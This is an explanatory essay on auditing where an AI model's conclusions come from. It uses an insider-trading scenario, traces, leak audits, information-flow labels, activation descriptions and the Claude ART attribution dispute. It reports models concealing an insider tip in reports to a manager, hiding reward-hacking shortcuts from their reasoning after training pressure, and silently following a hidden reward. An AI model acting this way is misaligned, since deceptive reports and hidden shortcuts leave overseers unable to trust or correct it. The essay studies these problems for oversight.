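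There is still a good case for reading traces. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a second AI model could read the first model's reasoning and catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. This could work far better than watching only the first model's actions and outputs. The monitor could also be the weaker model, as GPT-4o was when it monitored o3-mini, so a firm could afford to have every trace read. This would catch some leaks, but it would be wrong to treat the remaining traces as cleared.

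### The agent with an insider tip

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, built a simulation similar to the merger case. GPT-4 played an investment manager who received an insider tip about a merger, bought the shares, and then had to report the trade to a manager. The prompt did not tell it to lie, but in its reports GPT-4 did not mention the tip and gave another reason for the trade.

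Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the experiment does not show that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own, because the prompt supplied the role, the pressure to perform and the opportunity. How often GPT-4 traded on the tip also depended heavily on whether its instructions permitted or discouraged such trades. The objection is fair when applied to a claim about the model's intentions, but Amy has a false report either way, and real firms also give their models roles and profit targets.

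Later models have produced similar reports. *When Agents Collude* (2026) prints a transcript in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, makes the trade and reasons privately that the report should leave out the insider information. When asked directly about prior knowledge, it tells Amy that its decisions rested "solely on the publicly available market data." Human traders have also prepared records that attribute insider trades to public information, but this model wrote down its plan to avoid the subject as well. An officer who could read the private reasoning would have caught the deception immediately. One transcript cannot show how often this happens.

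Shkolnikov ran variations of the simulation on two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how strongly each favored concealing the tip before it answered. In one comparison, every version of the prompt gave Alpha a reason to hide the tip, because naming a nonpublic source in its report would reverse the trade. Some versions also told Alpha to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. That instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. An officer who finds a misleading report should therefore read the model's instructions before blaming the model, because a person may have told it to give that explanation.

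### Hiding a source or not knowing it

A model may leave out a source because it has no accurate account of what caused its answer, which is a reason to stop asking it and look for other evidence. If it is instead concealing the source, there is reason to distrust everything else it reports.

A guessing game in Shkolnikov's paper shows how a model can report doing something it never did. The prompt told the model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE." Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. Yet when the researcher later asked which option the model had chosen, it named one, and the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt itself assigned a secret choice, the models could recall it, putting about 99.9% of their probability on the right option.

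Explanations followed the same pattern. After picking an option at random, a model gave reasons that fitted it. If the officer asks on Friday why the model gave the merger a 90% chance on Monday, the model composes its reasons then, from whatever text is in its context. Monday's trace is better evidence because the model wrote it before answering, so the officer should save it.

A model that is concealing its source should answer differently depending on what the listener already knows, while a model that cannot tell where its answer came from has no reason to. Shkolnikov tested this by telling the model either that Amy had seen the tip or that she knew only what the report told her, then asking the model whether it had received nonpublic information. With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not know about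 the tip. The tip was in the prompt, so both models had the information they needed to answer truthfully.

That effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. A false denial can also happen by chance, since models usually generate words partly at random. In a separate test with a factual log, the models sometimes gave the false answer even when they had assigned the true one a higher probability. An officer should ask the question several times, in both forms, before treating one denial as concealment.

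These tests used open models of moderate size, so they do not give a rate for the most capable commercial ones. They also put the tip in the prompt, whereas a model could have learned of a merger from its training text. It may then know the fact without any record of where it read it, and "I inferred it from public filings" might be its best guess about how it knows.

### Training a model to look clean

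A firm that dislikes what it reads in a model's reasoning traces may be tempted to train the model to write better ones. Google accidentally did something similar. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

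Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 at the end. Undisclosed shortcuts would have increased from 11 to 46, while disclosed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a great improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts. A trace that mentions no shortcut also became much weaker evidence that the model didn't take one. It would lower a 20% suspicion to under 3% at the starting rate, but only to about 8% at the final rate.

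This was a small run that did not produce a released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

A firm could unintentionally train a model to hide its sources. Suppose its reviewers mark down any explanation that cites a restricted file, and the developer trains the model on those marks. The model can earn full marks by leaving the file alone, or by using it and citing something else. The reviewers see only the explanation, so they reward both equally. To discourage the model from opening the file, the firm should penalize the access itself, which a log can record, and leave the explanation out of the grading.

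OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* also found that rewarding a model for reasoning that passed the monitor could produce more capable and better-behaved agents, provided the training pressure was not too strong. However, a firm cannot easily tell when the pressure is too strong, because the reasoning traces look clean either way.

Leaving the trace out of the reward does not guarantee that it is honest either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep a model's behavior close to what it was before training. The model learned to take shortcuts while its trace described solving the problem properly. The penalty probably favored such traces because the earlier model would have written an honest-sounding solution. According to Young, models in Anthropic's 2025 study learned to exploit hints when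 training rewarded only the final answer, but they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

### When is an explanation complete?

Hint experiments work only for hints that somebody thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general test, published in May 2026. They call an explanation complete if, once we know it, the prompt tells us nothing more about the answer. In symbols,

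I(P; A | C) ≈ 0,

where P is the prompt, A the answer and C the reasoning trace (C is for "chain of thought"). The quantity on the left is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the prompt reduces our uncertainty about the answer when we have already read the trace.

Suppose half of the firm's prompts include the draft agreement. The model answers "merger" when the draft is there and "no merger" otherwise, but writes the same trace about public signals each time. Someone who reads only the trace has a 50% chance of guessing the answer, but would know it for certain if they also saw the prompt. The prompt therefore adds one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer, so the trace is as incomplete as it could be. If the draft only raised the share of "merger" answers from 50% to 95%, the prompt would add about 0.2 bits. If the trace mentioned the draft every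 time the model used it, the prompt would add zero bits.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, so Jia and colleagues estimate it in two ways. One is to block the model's answer from drawing directly on the prompt, which leaves it only the trace, and measure how far its probabilities shift:

D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The other is to calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each word, and what share of that sensitivity falls on the prompt. A large share suggests that the model took a shortcut from prompt to answer.

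Besides completeness, they require the trace to be sufficient, meaning that a reader could predict the answer from it, and necessary, meaning that changing it would change the answer. A model that settles on its answer first and then writes a plausible justification can pass the sufficiency test but should fail the necessity test.

Jia and colleagues tested their measures on cases where two models had changed their answers after a hint. Four other AI models judged that Qwen3-8B had acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures and the sufficiency measure ranked the two models correctly. A divergence-based measure of necessity ranked them in the wrong order, and the divergence-based measure of completeness became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer. The correct rankings are encouraging but weak evidence, because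 a measure with no merit would rank two models correctly half the time.

A trace can also look complete on this test just because it states the answer. If it ends with "so the probability is 90%," a reader can predict the answer perfectly from that sentence and the prompt adds nothing, even if every reason before it was invented. In Shkolnikov's experiments, about 87% of the traces stated the answer before they ended, so Shkolnikov had to cut them off before that point to measure them fairly. Cutting helps, but a trace with a false argument that leads convincingly to 90% would still look complete.

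Jia and colleagues also used the idea in training. They left the rewards unchanged and restricted how the model could learn from each attempt, for example by preventing training from strengthening direct links between prompt and answer. Shortcuts then became more visible in the traces, both in arithmetic problems with hints and in code repair. This method avoids the incentive in Google's accidental run because it does not reward the model for a clean-looking explanation.

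An incomplete trace gives an overseer reason to check what was in the prompt, but it does not establish illicit access. A trace fails the test whether it leaves out a public filing or the stolen draft, and a trace that openly relies on the draft can pass. A model that learned about the merger in training could also pass, because the test compares the trace only with the prompt.

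## Can a conclusion be traced to the evidence behind it?

An officer can check the facts in a model's explanation without trusting the explanation itself. If it cites a supplier's filing, the officer can look up when the filing became public. Provenance is the record of which sources a conclusion rests on, where they came from and when. An overseer can try to establish provenance from the model's stated reasons, from a log of what it read, by repeating the task with cleared evidence, or by examining the model's internal workings.

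### Dating and weighing each claim

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* splits the rationale a model writes for a forecast into separate factual claims and finds the earliest date the public could have known each one. A claim is leaked if that date is later than the date of the supposed forecast. The method needs no search for definitions, which are never leaked, or for statements of the outcome, which always are. For other claims, it checks publication dates, on the web if necessary.

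A leaked claim matters more if it changed the forecast, so the method also calculates each claim's Shapley value. It shows the model different combinations of the claims, asks for a forecast each time, and averages each claim's effect on the forecast over all the orders in which the claims could be added.

Suppose the rationale in the merger case contains three claims: a supplier's contract would lapse on a change of ownership, one company had cancelled its investor day, and the two boards had approved a merger agreement. The first two were public by Monday, but the third became public only on Thursday. The model's forecasts might be as follows:

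| Claims the model sees | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Contract | 30% |
| Investor day | 20% |
| Agreement | 80% |
| Contract and investor day | 40% |
| Contract and agreement | 85% |
| Investor day and agreement | 85% |
| All three | 90% |

Three claims can arrive in six orders. The agreement adds 70 points in the two orders where it comes first and 50 in the two where it comes last. It adds 55 when only the contract comes before it and 65 when only the investor day does. Its Shapley value is the average:

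(70 + 70 + 50 + 50 + 55 + 65) ÷ 6 = 60.

The same calculation gives 12.5 for the contract and 7.5 for the investor day. The three values add up to 80 points, the full rise from 10% to 90%. The leaked share is the leaked claims' part of that total, 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. (If some claims lower the forecast, the method ignores the minus signs.)

Three claims require eight forecasts, but twenty would require more than a million. For rationales with more than eight claims, the method therefore uses a sample of at most 1,200 combinations.

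In one real case, a model had to forecast, as of September 1, 2018, whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Its rationale contained seven claims. Three concerned a settlement with the SEC, which the model dated to late August, but a search showed that the settlement became public on September 29. A fourth claim, which had the most influence on the forecast, revealed the answer by giving the size of Musk's fine. The leaked share was 46%. An auditor who accepted the model's dates would have missed three of the four leaks.

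In this case, the checker wrongly classed three dated events, including Musk's tweet, as timeless facts and accepted them without a search. The events had happened before September, but a leak classed the same way would also have been accepted.

The paper applied the method to 2,769 yes-or-no questions and three models: Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models might have memorized the outcomes of 1,942 older questions, but not those of the other 827, which resolved after every model's training cutoff. The table gives the average leaked share for each model, in the order listed above.

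| Method | Older questions | Newer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later events | 5.2%, 2.7%, 1.0% | 0.6%, 0.5%, 0.2% |
| Instruction plus date-filtered search | 13.1%, 8.9%, 4.7% | 16.7%, 17.0%, 18.5% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 3.7%, 2.7%, 4.2% |

The tiny shares on newer questions without search mean that the method rarely raises a false alarm. With search, the shares rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%. The models had no memory of those outcomes, so the leaks must have come from pages that the date filter let through.

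TimeSPEC is the paper's procedure for preventing such leaks. The model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast, and a second program checks the date of every claim in the draft. If any claim fails, the model searches again and writes a new rationale. Finally, the model is prompted to forecast using only the question and the approved claims. TimeSPEC's Brier scores on older questions were only 0.003 to 0.015 worse than those from ordinary date-filtered search.

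Some of TimeSPEC's success comes from using the same prompt to judge dates in both the procedure and the audit, so a claim that passes the first check will probably pass the second.

More seriously, the audit covers only the reasons a model writes down, which may not be its real ones. A model that had read the draft agreement could cite only the contract and the investor day, and its leaked share would be zero. Claude's 1.0% on older questions may therefore mean either that it rarely used its memory of the outcomes or that it rarely mentioned them.

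Memory can distort the weights too, because the forecasts that determine them come from the model under audit. If that model has memorized the merger, it may forecast 85% before it is given any claims. The claims can then add only a few points, and the audit divides those points among them and leaves out the 85%.

### Labels that follow the data

A log of a model's tool use doesn't depend on the model's own account. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes such a log as a series of steps, each with the tool's name, the model's instructions to it and the result. An overseer can label each result, for example "public" or "deal team only," and have the software pass the labels on to whatever the model writes next.

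This technique is called information-flow control, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, describes it mainly as a security measure. For instance, the technique can stop text on an untrusted web page from triggering a payment. A firm could also use it to keep a restricted file from influencing a trade.

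The strict rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives a model's response the labels of everything in its input. If the labels are correct and complete, a forecast labelled only "public" cannot have come from a restricted file that the model opened through its tools. But a forecast labelled "deal team only" did not necessarily come from that file.

The rule has to be this strict because a language model takes in its whole input as one stream and may combine any parts of it. If the model is given 50 documents, nobody can easily tell which of them influenced a sentence it writes. In an ordinary program, by contrast, an engineer can see which numbers go into a sum.

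As a result, restrictive labels spread quickly. Suppose 2% of a firm's files are restricted and the model reads 50 files, chosen independently, for each report. About 64% of the reports will inherit the restriction, because the chance that at least one of the 50 files is restricted is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰. If another model then reads three of those reports, its answer has about a 95% chance of inheriting the restriction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Once nearly every document has every label, the labels no longer distinguish one document from another.

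The paper suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1 and passes the label on only if the source helped cause the new text. That would prevent much of the spread of labels, but the system then has to judge whether the model used what it read. The strict rule avoids that hard question, just as the SEC's awareness standard avoids the need to show that a trader used inside information.

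Labels are also reliable only if people assign them correctly. If whoever left the draft agreement in a shared folder didn't mark it as confidential, a forecast based on it would appear to use only permitted information. Anything a model remembers from training has no label.

### The clean re-run

If a log shows that the model read a restricted file, the overseer can test whether the conclusion can be reached without that file. The test is a clean re-run, in which the model repeats the task with only cleared evidence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* cites a version by Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify which messages influenced a response and then regenerate the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the old one and can carry a less restrictive label. The last step of TimeSPEC is also a clean re-run.

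In the merger case, the officer could give a fresh copy of the model only documents that were public by Monday, with no access to the shared folder or Monday's conversation. Running it 100 times would help the officer estimate how often the model would reach 90% by honest inference, which the officer previously had to guess.

Suppose 60 of the 100 re-runs reach 90%, and a model that had read the draft would reach 90% 95 times out of 100. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, so a 1% suspicion of illicit access rises only to 1.6%. If only two re-runs reach 90%, the ratio is 47.5 and the same 1% suspicion rises to about 32%.

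A successful re-run shows that the permitted evidence was sufficient, but not that the first run relied on it. The model may have had good public evidence and also read the draft. Similarly, the defense expert at Rajaratnam's trial testified about what an investor could have done, which didn't show what Rajaratnam relied on. Courts face a related problem when they ask whether evidence had an independent source.

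A failed re-run can also mislead. One question in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* was how much the basketball player Kevin Durant's next contract would pay him per year, as of June 23, 2019. He signed a week later for about $41.1 million a year. A model told to ignore later events answered $41.0 million, and the claim that most influenced its answer was about the signing. TimeSPEC kept that claim out and answered $29.5 million.

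The paper calls this error honest. But the first model's rationale also included the public fact that league rules capped the salary of a player with Durant's experience at about $39.9 million. A forecaster who expected a star to get the maximum would have been within 3% of the right answer, so the re-run's failure doesn't prove that an accurate forecast needed the leak.

A re-run can also show that a leak made little difference. In a case about disability benefits, all five of a model's claims described the court's ruling, which came after the forecast date, so the leaked share was 100%. The model gave the woman who had appealed no chance of winning. With those claims removed, TimeSPEC gave her a 15% chance. She lost, so the leak improved the Brier score by only 0.0225.

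### Choosing evidence with hindsight

The result of a re-run depends on who chooses the cleared evidence. An officer who knows the merger happened will remember the cancelled investor day and the supplier's contract, and may leave out the many public documents that pointed the other way.

Selecting the evidence can have a large effect. The weak signals in the earlier example point toward a merger in 60% of cases where one is coming and 40% of cases where none is. Among 100 such signals about two companies that are *not* merging, about 40 will still point toward a merger. If someone shows a model only 15 of those 40, and the model starts from even odds and treats them as a fair sample, it will reach odds of 1.5¹⁵, or about 438 to 1, in favor of a merger that isn't happening. All 15 documents would be public and correctly dated.

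The model can make the same kind of selection. In another test in the paper, it had to rank five health-care stocks by their returns over the six months from December 1, 2019. Moderna, which went on to develop a Covid-19 vaccine, did best. With only an instruction to ignore later events, the model ranked all five correctly and cited the pandemic. Under TimeSPEC, it still ranked Moderna first but cited the stock's recovery during 2019, and the leaked share was 0%.

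An honest analyst might have made the same choice, and a random ranking would put Moderna first one time in five. But the model had learned in training how well Moderna did, and that knowledge may have guided which facts it looked for. A reader can't tell from the approved claims whether the model based its ranking on the facts or looked for facts to support a ranking it already favored. Restricting the final prompt to approved claims doesn't solve this, since the model answering it still has the knowledge from its training. The paper acknowledges that TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

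The officer can reduce the problem by setting a rule for the evidence in advance, such as including every filing and news report about either company from the previous 90 days. Running the same procedure on similar pairs of companies that did not merge would also help. If the model gives those pairs 90% too, a 90% forecast for the real merger means little. The model in the re-run must not have learned the outcome in training, so the officer may need to use a weaker one trained only on text from before Monday.

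### Matching answers to training text

When a model may have learned the outcome in training, an overseer with access to the training text can look for the source there. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an open OLMo 2 model's training data. It finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of typical length takes about 4.5 seconds. For example, when the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the system found documents containing the same words.

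Such a match can give an investigator a useful lead, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The phrase "subject to regulatory approval" appears in many merger announcements, so finding it in the training text would not show that the model had read about this merger. Like other word-matching searches, this one misses paraphrases.

Even small changes can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a rival method, because each new name interrupted the match and the remaining fragments appeared in many documents.

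Influence functions address causation more directly by estimating how much a particular training document contributed to an answer. They use the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to its internal settings affect its output. Liu and colleagues considered them effective on a small scale but too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace is fast because it doesn't estimate influence.

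Both methods require the training data. If the data is private, the developer could still run them, but an outside overseer would have to take the developer's word for the result.

### Putting a model's internal activity into words

A model's internal activity may show what it relied on even if its answer doesn't. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports training one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

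Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A log would have shown the mismatch, but not where 491 came from. Descriptions of Claude's internal activity indicated that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then gone back to its own figure. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an answer, supported this, indicating that Claude had drawn on both numbers but more strongly on its own.

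In another test, the researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to adjust the model's internal state. After that, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. An overseer could in principle test a suspected source this way by altering the model's internal representation of the draft agreement and checking whether the forecast falls.

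The descriptions have even helped trace a behavior to training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before the model switched languages, the descriptions referred to the user as possibly foreign. This led the researchers to search for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

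However, the descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby points in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. This is a serious weakness for an officer investigating a leak, who needs to know whether the model drew on a restricted draft of a merger agreement or a newspaper's speculation about it. A description may correctly indicate that the model's reasoning involved the agreement but get the source wrong.

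More training may not make descriptions of a model's activations more accurate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also added more unsupported details. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat. Chen's alternative method, which trains on the range of activations that fit a description, kept the gain in usefulness while adding fewer false details.

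*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the method's basic test, which is whether an activation can be accurately reconstructed from its description. A description that passes has identified the right activation but may still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a visitor who asks for "the German lady on the third floor" may find the right person even if she is Austrian. The experiment with odd numbers partly answers the objection, because changing a description's meaning changed the model's behavior in the expected direction. But that experiment was simple and had a known answer, and it doesn't show that other descriptions are accurate.

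The need for such tools is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which parts of its context led to its decision.

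According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defense. They can still suggest where to look. If descriptions of the model's activity on Monday repeatedly refer to a signed agreement, the officer should search the logs again for the document it came from.

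## What if a model's discovery matches someone's unpublished work?

Tracing a conclusion to its source is harder when the possible source is a private draft. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had discovered a system of genes in viruses. Within days a biologist in Copenhagen replied that his team already knew about the system but had not published it, and that the team had shared unpublished work with Claude.

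### What the agents found

The system occurs in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system used in modern gene editing. Anthropic named its discovery ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

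*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's scientists gave the agents one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports. One agent found ART outside the main line of the search. While looking through the DNA next to an odd enzyme, it noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye." Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked whether any known system had the same layout and what other researchers had published.

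Laboratory work showed that infected bacteria turn the array into distinct short RNAs, but Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), last updated on October 28, still describes their function as unknown. The dispute is therefore about who noticed a pattern and how they noticed it.

Anthropic's documents differ on how much people contributed. The announcement credits Claude with finding ART "with only high-level direction from our scientists." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the technical report describes a search that ran without human intervention and a later analysis in which the scientists gave the directions and Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely."

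### What Mestre alleges

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. According to Bot Mutiny, he first found them in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons." He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year.

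The team had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given Claude unpublished information. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account.

Mestre's first concern was that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a Turkish summary of the Times story, reports that he asked whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or was partly guided by his team's work. He decided to stop using Claude. Martínez Ron (2026) covered the story under a headline about stolen ideas, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*.

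In October he was more cautious than that headline, telling CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had, Recul reports. He thought it more plausible that the search had drawn on far more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. But he stood by his claim of overlap, saying, "It is essentially the same finding."

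Anthropic replied in September that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Most of this is compatible with Mestre's account. He may have seen the array first, and Claude may still have found it without his help.

### Four explanations and the records that could test them

| Explanation | Record that would help confirm or exclude it |
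|---|---|
| Claude found the array independently in the same public data | Complete logs of the search, including everything the agents read before they first mentioned the array |
| Anthropic trained Claude on what the team had shared | The training data, the dates of the team's chats and the date when Anthropic stopped collecting data |
| People steered the search | The full brief, any earlier or abandoned runs, and the scientists' messages about them |
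| Claude and the team both drew on an earlier source | The papers, talks and database notes available to each, with their dates |

More than one of these could be true. For example, a scientist might have pointed the agents toward a promising group of enzymes after reading an old paper, and an agent might then have noticed the repeats on its own.

Anthropic has published some evidence for independent discovery. In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognizing the repeats. They attribute this to internal signals in the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This explains well how an agent could notice the array once it had the DNA, but it is weaker evidence about why the agent was looking there. A model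 that had absorbed a draft about these enzymes might pay more attention to them without mentioning the reason, or being able to report it.

Dates could rule out training as the source. The enzyme appeared in earlier studies, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the most important chats are those that mention the array. If Mestre's team first described the array to Claude after Anthropic had finished collecting Mythos 5's training data, the model cannot have learned about it from those chats in training. Mestre can supply the date of the first chat that mentions the array, and Anthropic can supply the date it finished collecting the data.

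If the chats came first, someone would have to search the training data. The settings on the team's accounts would also be relevant, because Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 to allow training on chats if users permit it. Permission would not prove that the chats were used, however. The search should also cover any summaries or practice problems that Anthropic might have derived from chats, because a denial about "transcripts" may not extend to them. An outsider could not determine whether the chats were used by testing the model, since even the best tests usually fail to detect a single document that appeared only once in the training data.

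Mestre favors steering as the explanation, and it may be the easiest one to check. The brief, as Constantin describes it, doesn't mention repeats or phages. If the full version included an instruction to look for repeats beside the enzyme, the scientists supplied a large part of the discovery. The number of earlier runs also matters, because a team that tries twenty briefs and reports only the one that worked has contributed more than that brief suggests. Steering would be illicit only if the scientists had seen the Copenhagen drafts. Either way, Claude would deserve less credit, and its next search might go worse without the same people.

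Other researchers may also have known about the array already. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system similar in some ways. If many people knew about the array, Anthropic's claim of novelty is weaker. The inference that Claude got it from Mestre's drafts is also weaker, because they would be just one of several possible sources. Searching papers, conference abstracts and database notes by date could show whether any of them described the array before either team did.

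### Access and similarity

Courts have long had to decide whether someone copied a work or created the same thing independently. In American copyright law, a plaintiff without direct evidence of copying can prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. Independent creation is a complete defense, even if the works are identical.

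In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), amateur songwriter Ronald Selle accused the Bee Gees of copying his song in "How Deep Is Your Love". He had performed his song two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies. A music professor testified that the two songs could not have been written independently, and the jury found for Selle. The trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeals court agreed, because Selle could only speculate about how the Bee Gees had heard his song. The appeals court added that similarity can substitute for evidence of access only when it rules out every explanation except copying, including coincidence, independent creation and a common earlier source. The Bee Gees also had a work tape from the session at which they wrote the song. Claude's session transcripts are the closest equivalent in the ART dispute, but a tape or transcript cannot show what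 its maker had been exposed to beforehand.

In 1976, George Harrison lost a copyright case because a judge found that his "My Sweet Lord" copied the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine," although not deliberately. The judge concluded that Harrison had heard the earlier song and subconsciously reused it. Similarly, if Anthropic had trained Claude on the drafts, everyone involved could sincerely believe that Claude had made the discovery independently.

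Mestre has a stronger case for access than Selle did, since Anthropic's service held his drafts. But showing that a company had a work is not enough to prove access. In *Jones v. Blige* (2009), two songwriters had sent a recording to Universal, the parent company of Mary J. Blige's label, and an appeals court still required evidence that the recording could have reached the people who wrote her song. For ART, that would mean evidence of a route from Mestre's account to the model or to the scientists. Anthropic denies that either route existed, and nobody has published evidence of one.

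Outsiders can't judge the similarity yet because the Copenhagen work is unpublished. A neutral biologist could confidentially compare dated drafts with the agents' reports. These tests are useful here for weighing evidence, not for predicting who would win a lawsuit. Copyright would protect the wording of Mestre's drafts but not a fact about viral DNA.

### When the data force the same answer

The professor in the Bee Gees case was comparing melodies, which a songwriter can choose, whereas a biologist cannot choose what is in a virus's DNA. The enzyme, its neighbor and the repeats are next to each other, so any competent person who examines that stretch will probably report all three. Suppose an independent observer would do so 90% of the time and someone who had read the drafts 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, so the match is almost no evidence of copying.

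The agents had more freedom in choosing where to look, but they were looking for oddities, and a long run of repeats beside an enzyme is very odd. If they had instead picked 19 of their 3,564 candidate families at random, a given family would have been among them about one time in 188, and Claude's landing on Mestre's system would have been a striking coincidence. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes a complaint that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. If that is right, two groups could easily find the same cluster.

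An examiner should therefore look for matches that the DNA does not determine, such as an arbitrary threshold for deciding which enzymes belong to the family, or an error copied from a draft. If an agent had used the team's nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", during the search, it would very likely have seen the team's work. Even that would not be quite conclusive, because biologists call a related group of systems retrons, and someone else who found one in a jumbo phage might make the same pun.

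### Independent derivation and clean rooms

Trade-secret law distinguishes these cases by how someone obtained the information. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition" from its definition of improper means. If Claude worked out the array from public DNA, this rule would permit it, however carefully Mestre had guarded his drafts. If Anthropic had instead taken the array from a customer's private files, that would not be independent derivation, even if Claude could have worked out the array itself.

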